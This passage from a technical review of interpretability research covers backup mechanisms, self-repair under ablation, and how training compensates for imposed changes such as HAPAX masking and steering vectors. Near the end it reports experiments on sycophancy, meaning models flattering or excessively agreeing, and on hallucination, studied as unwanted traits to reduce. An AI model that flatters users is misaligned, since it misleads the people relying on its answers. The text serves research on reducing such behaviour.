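Sometimes researchers suppress a mechanism throughout training and the ability appears anyway. The mechanism may still have produced the ability in the baseline run.

### Preemption

Philosophers call this problem preemption. Suppose a guard locks a door at nine, and a second guard comes by at ten to lock it if it is still unlocked. The door is locked at midnight because of the first guard, but the second guard would have locked it if he hadn't. Testing whether something is a cause by asking if the effect would have happened without it gives the wrong answer in this case.

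Training can create backups of this kind because the gradient depends on the errors that remain, as in softmax saturation. If a mechanism has already raised the correct token's probability to 95%, the gradient on that token's score has magnitude 0.05. If the mechanism is missing and the probability is only 10%, the magnitude is 0.9, so any alternative gets a signal 18 times as strong. A substitute might therefore form only in the intervened run. This may have happened in the suppressed BERT models, where Chen and colleagues inferred an alternative strategy.

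When an ability survives suppression of a mechanism, there are three main explanations. The baseline may have used the mechanism while the intervened run found a substitute, neither run may have used it, or the suppression may have left enough of it to produce the ability. A single run that gains the ability with the mechanism well suppressed refutes the claim that the mechanism is necessary in general. Researchers can test for the first possibility, called preemption, by examining the baseline run or by blocking the substitute as well. If preemption occurred, the ability should depend on the original mechanism once the substitute is blocked.

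### Removing the incentive to copy

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models, and not just in literal copying. Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that appears only once in a text. The method masks the loss at position *j* if the same pair of neighbouring tokens has occurred earlier in the passage:

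(*x*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ) for some *i* < *j*.

If "Dursleys" is a single token and a passage has already contained "the Dursleys", predicting "Dursleys" after a later "the" doesn't count towards the loss. Predicting it after a word it has not followed before does count, because an induction head could not have made that prediction.

They trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from scratch, each with 1 billion parameters, for 19,900 steps. The rule masked 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

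Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the attention pattern directly. When they penalised prefix matching on random sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but kept it on ordinary text. When they applied the penalty to the training text, prefix matching fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to attend one position further along and read the token from there. They also reset the weights of any head that became too good at prefix matching. In a smaller model, this produced about three times the usual number of induction heads. In each case the training data still rewarded copying, and the model still learned to do it.

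### Whether the mask suppressed copying

As a manipulation check, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and asked for the last. They also trained a model with a mask that left out the same number of positions per passage but chose them at random. This sham intervention tested whether the smaller training signal alone could explain the loss of copying.

| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on held-out text (nats) |
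|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The random mask made almost no difference, so the effect depended on which positions were masked. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, meaning they put more than 80% of their attention, on average, on the token to be copied. In the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the heads that still attended to the right token no longer raised its probability. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct answer less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

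### Tasks that need a new answer

Şahin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task that a model can learn from examples in its prompt. In an extractive task, the answer is part of the question, as when the model must pick the first of five listed words. The HAPAX model did much worse at this, with 17.1% accuracy against 95.6%. In an abstractive task, the model must produce something new, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt".

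Şahin and colleagues used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. On most tasks, both models did better with five examples than with one, which suggests that they were learning from the prompt and not just recalling facts. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by copying. The researchers therefore repeated the tests using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

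| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
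| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models' accuracy began to rise at similar points in training when the examples did not contain the answer. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the developmental link between induction heads and abstractive learning is weaker than researchers had thought.

The score Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse over training in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared. HAPAX therefore supports the link between induction heads and the original score, but counts against extending that link to abstractive tasks.

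### How far the HAPAX result goes

A side effect of the masking rule probably explains much of why the sentence-level tasks, which include classifying news articles and judging sentiment, look like a serious exception. The loss counts at a position only if the correct next token has never followed the current token earlier in the passage. Training therefore stops rewarding the model for repeating earlier continuations and also rewards it for avoiding them.

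When every answer in a prompt follows the same punctuation mark, the HAPAX model avoids the answers already shown. This lowers its accuracy when the right answer is among them and raises it when it isn't. On the sentiment task, keeping the right answer out of the examples raised the HAPAX model's accuracy from 17.4% to 36.8%, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The standard test, which allows the right answer to appear in the examples, is therefore biased against HAPAX, and the test that excludes it is biased in HAPAX's favour.

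The best evidence comes from tasks where the right answer rarely appears in the examples. The HAPAX model put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and scored 42.3% against 29.6% on capital cities. Avoiding earlier answers can't by itself produce the right past tense, but it could explain some of the advantage, since the ordinary model sometimes copies a wrong answer from the examples.

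The HAPAX model could also still copy to some extent. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model's accuracy was still near 94%, the HAPAX model's was around 30%, more than double its accuracy at step 5,000. The remaining copying might have been enough to help with abstractive tasks.

A stricter version of the mask, which also covered near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, gives mixed evidence on this. It reduced repetition accuracy by 89%, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples excluded the answer. Perhaps the abstractive ability depended partly on copying. But the stricter mask removed 52.5% of the training signal, which could harm any ability, and the random mask was matched only to the milder version. Some abilities clearly survived,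 since the model trained with the stricter mask still reached 29.1% accuracy on capital cities and translated better than the ordinary model.

The random-mask run stopped at step 5,000, when abstractive learning had just begun. It shows that HAPAX suppressed copying specifically, but not how losing 31.7% of positions at random would affect the 34 tasks by the end of training. This limitation matters more for comparing the two models' scores than for the claim that the ability survived, since a weaker training signal should make the ability less likely to survive.

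The main comparison has one run of each kind, and its significance tests cover variation between test questions, not between seeds. Two more pairs of runs, with different seeds, hardware and numerical precision, showed the same pattern. Eight and nine heads passed the 80% mark in the ordinary models, compared with one and two under HAPAX, and abstractive ability again emerged at similar times. The result also held for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the HAPAX model scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. This is good evidence that abstractive learning can develop with much less copying, although the exact differences in accuracy are uncertain.

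### Function-vector heads

If induction heads are not responsible for abstractive learning, the leading alternative is function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task. They then insert that average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

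In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. Earlier experiments had probably overstated the importance of induction heads because some heads do both jobs.

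Induction heads may still matter during learning. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that they are an early version of function-vector heads, since many heads change from the first role to the second, but some function-vector heads never showed much induction. The researchers also consider whether the heads that seem to change role actually combine induction with something else. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with little induction still greatly impairs performance.

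HAPAX comes close to a direct test of the first conjecture. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed and that abstractive learning still depended on them, so strong induction heads are probably not a necessary first stage. The function-vector heads in ordinary models may still have developed from induction heads, with another route available if that one is blocked. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a mixture of influential heads in the language model GPT-J. Some behaved like induction heads on random tokens, while others attended to the example answers in the same way but showed no induction.

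In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, function-vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000, while accuracy on tasks learned from examples began to improve at around step 1,000, along with induction. Şahin and colleagues used the Pythia training settings and stopped at step 19,900. Their runs may therefore have covered only the beginning of function-vector development, and something other than function vectors may have supported abstractive learning before then.

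A network can also have two routes working at once. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In the language model Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, and removing the concept heads damaged translation. The model could still copy a list of English words after either removal, because either route can do it.

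With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The ability would appear to have survived if a test accepted any sentence with the same meaning, but not if it required exact copying. Researchers should therefore examine an intervened model's errors as well as its score.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, changing a network's architecture may change the algorithm it learns without affecting its accuracy. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They multiplied every attention weight in each network by a number α, then added 1 − α. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it always gives every position the same weight.

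They use the name Clock for the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found in ordinary networks. If each number *a* is at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), adding angles requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates, which attention can do. With uniform attention, the network instead takes the point halfway between the two inputs:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

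All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza, because the regions around these lines are shaped like slices. The score for a candidate answer *c* is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks the Pizza's score when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of both pairs is the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks get round this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. One Pizza network had 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

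Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. For each network, they measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs the same distance apart, divided by how much it varied overall. This ratio was 0.17 in a typical Pizza network and 0.85 in a typical Clock network. As they raised α, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. All the networks they compared reached 100% accuracy. On this account, attention that responds to the input produces the ability in ordinary networks, and the Pizza algorithm is a preempted backup.

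### The reply that both are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network use the same general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

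The networks do something similar with waves of different frequencies. Each wave picks out a group of likely answers, and the groups overlap most at the right one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They accept that the networks may carry out the steps differently, as two programs can implement the same search procedure with different data structures.

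Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They analysed the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs for a single frequency formed the same flat disc, which is the shape the Pizza predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures had almost the same distribution of neuron responses, although the small difference was statistically significant.

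This makes it doubtful that uniform attention leads to a new algorithm. It doesn't explain why the correct answer's score depends so much more on the distance between inputs in one network than in the other, so the networks probably still differ later in the computation. Either way, a network can learn modular addition perfectly without attention that responds to the input, and the dispute is only about whether it uses a different algorithm to do so.

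### When two circuits are the same route

McCracken and colleagues suggest that researchers have disagreed partly because they compare networks at different levels of description. They refer to neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. Two networks can match at one level and differ at the next.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formally define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this definition to two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of the network it came from than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if this is true every time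 and 1 if it is true only half the time, in which case the two networks count as equivalent.

Researchers tested the method on hand-built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high. Pairs with different sorting designs averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting design with a counting design scored 0.01. Because the score measures degrees of similarity, researchers still have to decide how high it must be for two routes to count as the same. The method also depends on knowing which components don't matter, which is hard to establish in a large model.

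Before intervening on training, researchers should define the target mechanism at a specific level of description. When Şahin and colleagues penalised prefix matching, their model copied from one position further along. This was a new route if the target was the usual attention pattern. But if the target was finding an earlier match and copying what followed, the model was still using it and the suppression had failed.

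### Telling a new route from incomplete suppression

Once researchers have defined the target, several measurements can help to separate the three explanations for an ability that survives:

| Measurement | Suppression was incomplete | The intervened run found a new route | The ability never used the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test what the target does, not just its attention pattern, in the intervened run | Still works in part | Absent | Absent |
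| Remove what is left of the target from the intervened run | Ability falls | Ability survives | Ability survives |
| Suppress the target more strongly during training | Ability weakens | Ability survives | Ability survives |
| Remove the target from the baseline when the ability first appears | Ability falls | Ability falls | Ability survives |
| Find the components that support the ability in the intervened run, and remove their counterparts from the baseline | Ability falls | Little effect | Ability falls |

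These are the results to expect in simple cases. If the baseline has two routes working in parallel, removing either may have little effect.

For HAPAX, the first measurement showed some remaining copying, and the third was ambiguous under the stricter mask. The last measurement favours the view that abstractive learning does not use induction heads directly, because function-vector heads support it in both models. But the two models' circuits differ. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually.

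The fourth measurement would be the most informative next step. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads only from finished models, but accuracy in ordinary models starts improving when induction heads appear. Researchers could test whether the first abstractive learning in an ordinary model depends on those heads by removing them from early checkpoints and using only prompts whose examples don't contain the right answer.

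## Self-repair and why removing a component understates its role

Removing induction heads from an early checkpoint shows what they contributed only if the rest of the network keeps working as before. Often it doesn't, because later layers receive a different input and some may produce more of what the missing heads supplied. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single forward pass and doesn't change the weights, so it is distinct from adaptation during training. Researchers often compare a baseline run with an intervened run by ablating components in both, but this can mislead them if one network repairs the damage better than the other.

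### Direct and total effects

If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, a token's logit is a sum of contributions from every component that writes to the residual stream. A component's direct effect *d* is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it recompute. An identity links the two:

Δlogit = Δ*d*(ablated component) + Σ Δ*d*(later components) + Δ(normalisation).

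*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit after a head is ablated, excluding the loss of the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After it is ablated, a later head adds 0.2 more than before, and a feed-forward layer that was subtracting 0.4 subtracts only 0.3. The logit falls by 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, less than half of the head's direct effect, because self-repair made up the other 0.3.

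The later head in this example is a backup, so ablation understates what the original head was doing, as in the preemption cases. The feed-forward layer, however, was already cancelling part of the original head's output in the intact network. That part never reached the answer, so the ablation score correctly excludes it. A low ablation score can result from either backup or cancellation.

Total effects can also be larger than direct effects. A previous-token head has almost no direct effect on the next token's logit, but an induction head needs its output to attend to the right token. Direct effects therefore measure importance well only for components near the end of a computation.

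### Removing one head and keeping only one

Removing Head 3 from Singh and colleagues' network lowered accuracy by about 1%, which makes the head look dispensable, but the network reached 98% accuracy with Head 3 alone. These results are compatible because removing Head 3 tests whether the other seven heads are enough without it, not whether Head 3 is enough by itself.

Suppose Head 3 adds 4 to the correct label's lead over the wrong one, and the other seven heads together add another 4. With a lead of 8, the correct label has a probability of 99.97%. Removing either Head 3 or the other seven heads cuts the lead to 4, but the probability only falls to 98.2%. The loss changes much more, rising about 54-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.018 nats.

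No head in this example changes its output when another is removed, so this is redundancy without self-repair. That fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the heads' contributions roughly add up, and Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads in language models don't seem to be repaired. Ablating one redundant head understates its role with or without self-repair.

The other seven heads could be ranked by the model's accuracy when only one of them was kept, but not by removing them one at a time. Accuracy was higher when the kept head attended more strongly to the correct label.

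### The Hydra effect

Researchers first found self-repair in the language model GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John that Dahiya and Blondin later used. A few heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablated these heads, other heads copied the name instead. One suggested explanation was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

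In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

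Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Layer normalisation causes some of the repair without any backup component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplied 0.5. Scaling up the remaining 9.5 by 2% gives 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

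### Repair as released opposition

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair on this task in GPT-2 small to two heads that lower the scores of names copied by the name movers. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair in general is the release of an opposition already present in the intact network. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps, from their value on one statement towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted

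*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when their signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the response at values in between. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

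The straight lines are good evidence that these components respond to the signal all the time, because a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would give a flat line and then a bend. They are weaker evidence of opposition, because a component can have a negative slope and still support the right answer in the intact network. For example, a component with *b* = 1.7 and γ = −1.1 contributes 0.6 normally and 1.7 when the signal is gone. Whether to call that increase released opposition or a growing backup is partly a choice of description.

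The balance between counterweights and other components may also differ on other tasks or among components chosen differently. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words associated with truth and falsity, and most of the evidence comes from a single task.

### Finding the backups

A dormant backup is hard to find because removing it from an intact network does nothing, just like removing an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each candidate *u* twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of heads *S*:

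score(*u*) = effect of removing *u* when *S* is absent − effect of removing *u* when *S* is present.

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output. A backup gets a high score because its effect is much larger once *S* is removed.

One test used GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three name mover heads and eight backup heads. Removing the name movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The effect of removing both groups together was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

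Gong and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well the score finds backups. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. In the first version of the paper, they reported an improvement from 0.33 to 0.91. In the revised version, ordinary single-head ablation scores 0.603 and their method scores 0.941.

When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The score therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does. They also removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

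The method has less support outside this well-studied circuit. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average agreement was weak, at 0.12.

### Comparing runs and checkpoints

An intervention during training can change how many heads share a function. Equal ablation scores in two runs then need not mean equal roles, as in this invented example:

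| | Head's direct effect | Made up by self-repair | Fall in logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline run | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Intervened run | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The head contributes four times as much in the baseline run, but an ablation study would report no difference.

Trained networks can differ this much in how they depend on single components, even without any deliberate intervention. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with general knowledge. The experimenters removed a group of heads that favoured the answer from general knowledge, then looked at the examples where this changed the model's answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing any one of these heads alone would have left the answer unchanged in 85.5% of those examples, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B.

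Redundancy can also make a head's ablation score fall over training while the head keeps its function. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) ablated single heads in Pythia models that could copy repeated text. In the smallest model, shortly after the ability appeared, a previous-token head and an induction head were each necessary. At the final checkpoint of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, removing any one head left accuracy at 0.95, the same as in the intact network. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the ability had grown from one or two to three. The comparison varies both model size and training time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

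A head's score may also fall because another head has taken over its function. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The 1-billion-parameter model was 99.0% accurate at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Two heads controlled the choice early in training, and a different head controlled it later. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar change in a much smaller Pythia model, where removing one head impaired the handling of ambiguous words early in training and removing another impaired it later.

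Yao and colleagues also counted the neurons needed to account for at least half of the agreement behaviour. The number generally fell during training, so researchers can't assume that networks become more redundant as they train. A head's ablation score could fall because the head has more backups, because its function has moved to other heads, or because the network has lost that function.

### Tests that allow for redundancy

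Joint ablation helps separate these cases. Researchers can rank the heads in each run on one set of prompts, then remove the top one, two, three and so on together while testing on another set. If the ability disappears only after three heads are removed in the baseline run, but after one in the intervened run, single-head scores aren't comparable between the runs. Researchers should update the ranking after each removal, as in Conditional Co-Ablation, because a backup head may score near zero until the main head is removed. Removing enough heads will damage any network, so they should also remove random groups of the same size for comparison and measure an unrelated ability.

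Keep-only tests show what a head or group of heads can do without its substitutes. They are easy to interpret in the network of Singh and colleagues because the eight second-layer heads do similar work. In a larger model, an induction head kept without any previous-token head would look useless, so researchers also have to keep the rest of its circuit. A head may also behave differently when its substitutes are missing, so a good keep-only score doesn't prove that it did the same work in the intact network.

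Gong and colleagues applied a keep-only test to a whole circuit. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with average values, then compared how the circuit and the full network responded to losing the name movers. The gap between the two responses was 0.47 for the circuit without backup heads. It fell to 0.24 when they added the eight heads their method ranked highest, but was 0.50 when they added eight random heads instead.

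Using several ablation strengths addresses the separate problem that the same procedure can disturb two networks by different amounts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves its activation from one unit above neutral to two units below, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength (λ = −2) instead of just removing it. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero doubles the signal in its original direction (λ = 2).

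If an intervention during training shifts the neuron's two values to 1 and −1, zero becomes the neutral value, and zero ablation removes the signal exactly. A baseline and an intervened network could therefore respond differently to zero ablation even if the neuron did the same job in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by moving the activation in equal steps between its two natural values in each run and comparing the whole response. They should be cautious about moving it past those values, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line pattern did not hold beyond full reversal.

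## How training adapts to an imposed change

When researchers impose a change on a network during training, its weights can shift to offset it. Unlike self-repair, this compensation through learning remains after the researchers remove the change. The network may then behave as if they had imposed the opposite change, much as someone leaning into a strong wind stumbles forward when the wind stops.

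### A simple model of compensation

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, describe this effect with a one-dimensional model. Suppose the training code adds a fixed amount β to a network's activations along one direction. Let *a* be the network's own contribution along that direction, *a*₀ its contribution before training, and *t* the total that the training examples favour. The network learns the value of *a* that minimises

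*J*(*a*) = (*w*/2)(*a* + β − *t*)² + (*r*/2)(*a* − *a*₀)²,

where *w* is the pressure to fit the examples and *r* is the resistance to moving away from the starting value. At the minimum, the derivative *w*(*a* + β − *t*) + *r*(*a* − *a*₀) is zero, so

*a* = (*w*(*t* − β) + *r a*₀) / (*w* + *r*).

Compared with training without an offset, the learned value shifts by −*w*β/(*w* + *r*), in the opposite direction to the offset. With *w* = 3, *r* = 1, *a*₀ = 0 and *t* = 1, the model gives these values:

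| Offset during training (β) | Total with the offset on (*a* + β) | Learned value, left when the offset is off (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| −0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

An offset of 0.5 raises the total by only 0.125 while it is on, because the network has learned to contribute 0.375 less. If *r* were zero, the compensation would be complete, and a researcher who measured only with the offset on would see no effect.

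The weights move this way for the same reason that gradients shrink when a softmax saturates. If an offset raises the probability of the target continuation from 50% to 88%, the gradient towards it falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so training changes the weights less. An equal offset in the other direction increases the gradient to 0.88.

Wang and colleagues present the model as an approximation. Real networks have many more ways to adapt than the model does, and they can offset a vector's effect on the output without producing the vector's exact negative.

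### Adding a sycophancy feature during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested for this reversal with sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) in three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. To look for a suitable direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each model wrote a sycophantic answer and an independent answer to each of 1,400 questions, and they chose the feature whose activation differed most between the two kinds of answer. When they added this feature's direction to the smallest model without further training, up to 87.7% of initially independent answers became sycophantic.

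They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, adding the same direction wherever the model was predicting part of an answer. They call this compensatory feature injection. They removed the injection before testing the models on 400 other questions.

In the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning produced 345 sycophantic answers out of 400. Fine-tuning with an injection of strength +5 produced 131, a reduction of 62.0%. Modest negative injections left the models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did. The injected direction makes a finished model more sycophantic, but injecting it only during training made the model learn less sycophancy, as the quadratic model predicts. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* provides some separate support for this reversal. In its experiments, steering against sycophancy during training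 was a better way to increase the trait than a training prompt that discouraged it.

Wang and colleagues also injected the directions of three random features. At high strengths in the largest model, these reduced sycophancy at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so a reduction alone is weak evidence that the feature's content matters. Comparing positive with negative injections is more informative, because general disruption should affect both in the same way. The next table gives the sycophancy rate after negative injection minus the rate after positive injection, in percentage points, averaged over strengths 1, 2 and 5.

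| Model | Sycophancy feature | Three random features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 36.8 | 1.2, 0.5, −5.8 |
| 9 billion parameters | 6.5 | 0.8, −1.1, 0.2 |
| 35 billion parameters | 41.0 | 15.0, −6.0, −14.5 |

This is good evidence of a targeted effect at small doses in the smallest and largest models. The result for the middle model is less certain, because the experiment used only one training seed and a gap of 6.5 points might not hold with another. Strong injections can also make answers repetitive or unclear, which lowers the measured sycophancy without any compensation.

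The researchers tested the fine-tuned models only with the injection off. The quadratic model predicts that with a positive injection on, the models would be slightly more sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning (the corresponding values in the quadratic model are 0.875 and 0.75). If they were much less sycophantic even with the injection on, compensation could not be the whole explanation.

### Preventative steering

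Compensatory feature injection adapts preventative steering, a method from the paper *Persona Vectors* (2025). In preventative steering, researchers find a direction in activation space for an unwanted trait, add it during fine-tuning, and remove it afterwards. The basic control is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which is equivalent to a steering strength of zero.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to hallucinate. Adding a hallucination vector during training returned the hallucination score to its original level and left fact accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the ordinarily fine-tuned model gave the same hallucination score but reduced accuracy to 37%. The same vector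 can therefore have very different side effects depending on whether it is applied during or after training, even when it reduces hallucination equally.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on data that did not encourage the trait, including answers that the model had generated itself. Steering still reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero. The usual explanation of preventative steering is that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to learn it, but here there was no trait to learn. The result is what we would expect if the weights were changing to counteract the vector. In the quadratic model, data that favour no change have *t* = *a*₀. If both are 0.3, an offset of 0.4 lowers the learned value from 0.3 to (3 × (−0.1) + 0.3)/4 = 0.

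Training may compensate for more of a steering vector's effects than its effect on the trait it is named for. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination. With the strongest steering, measured hallucination remained at 70% or more in every model. In the Llama model it was still 94.6%, but compliance with harmful requests on one standard test fell from 61.0% to 22.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the change in compliance was large in all three models. The vector probably affected refusals as well as hallucination, and training adapted to both effects.

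### Removing a concept or supplying it with an adapter

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, takes the opposite approach. It removes the part of the activations that lies in a chosen set of directions, in both the forward and the backward pass. For a single direction *d* of length one, this changes the activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*).

The network can't compensate along *d*, because the projection deletes whatever it writes there. As with a clamped activation, weights get no gradient through the deleted part. The network can still learn to represent the concept in other directions. The quadratic model does not describe this case because it allows only one direction.

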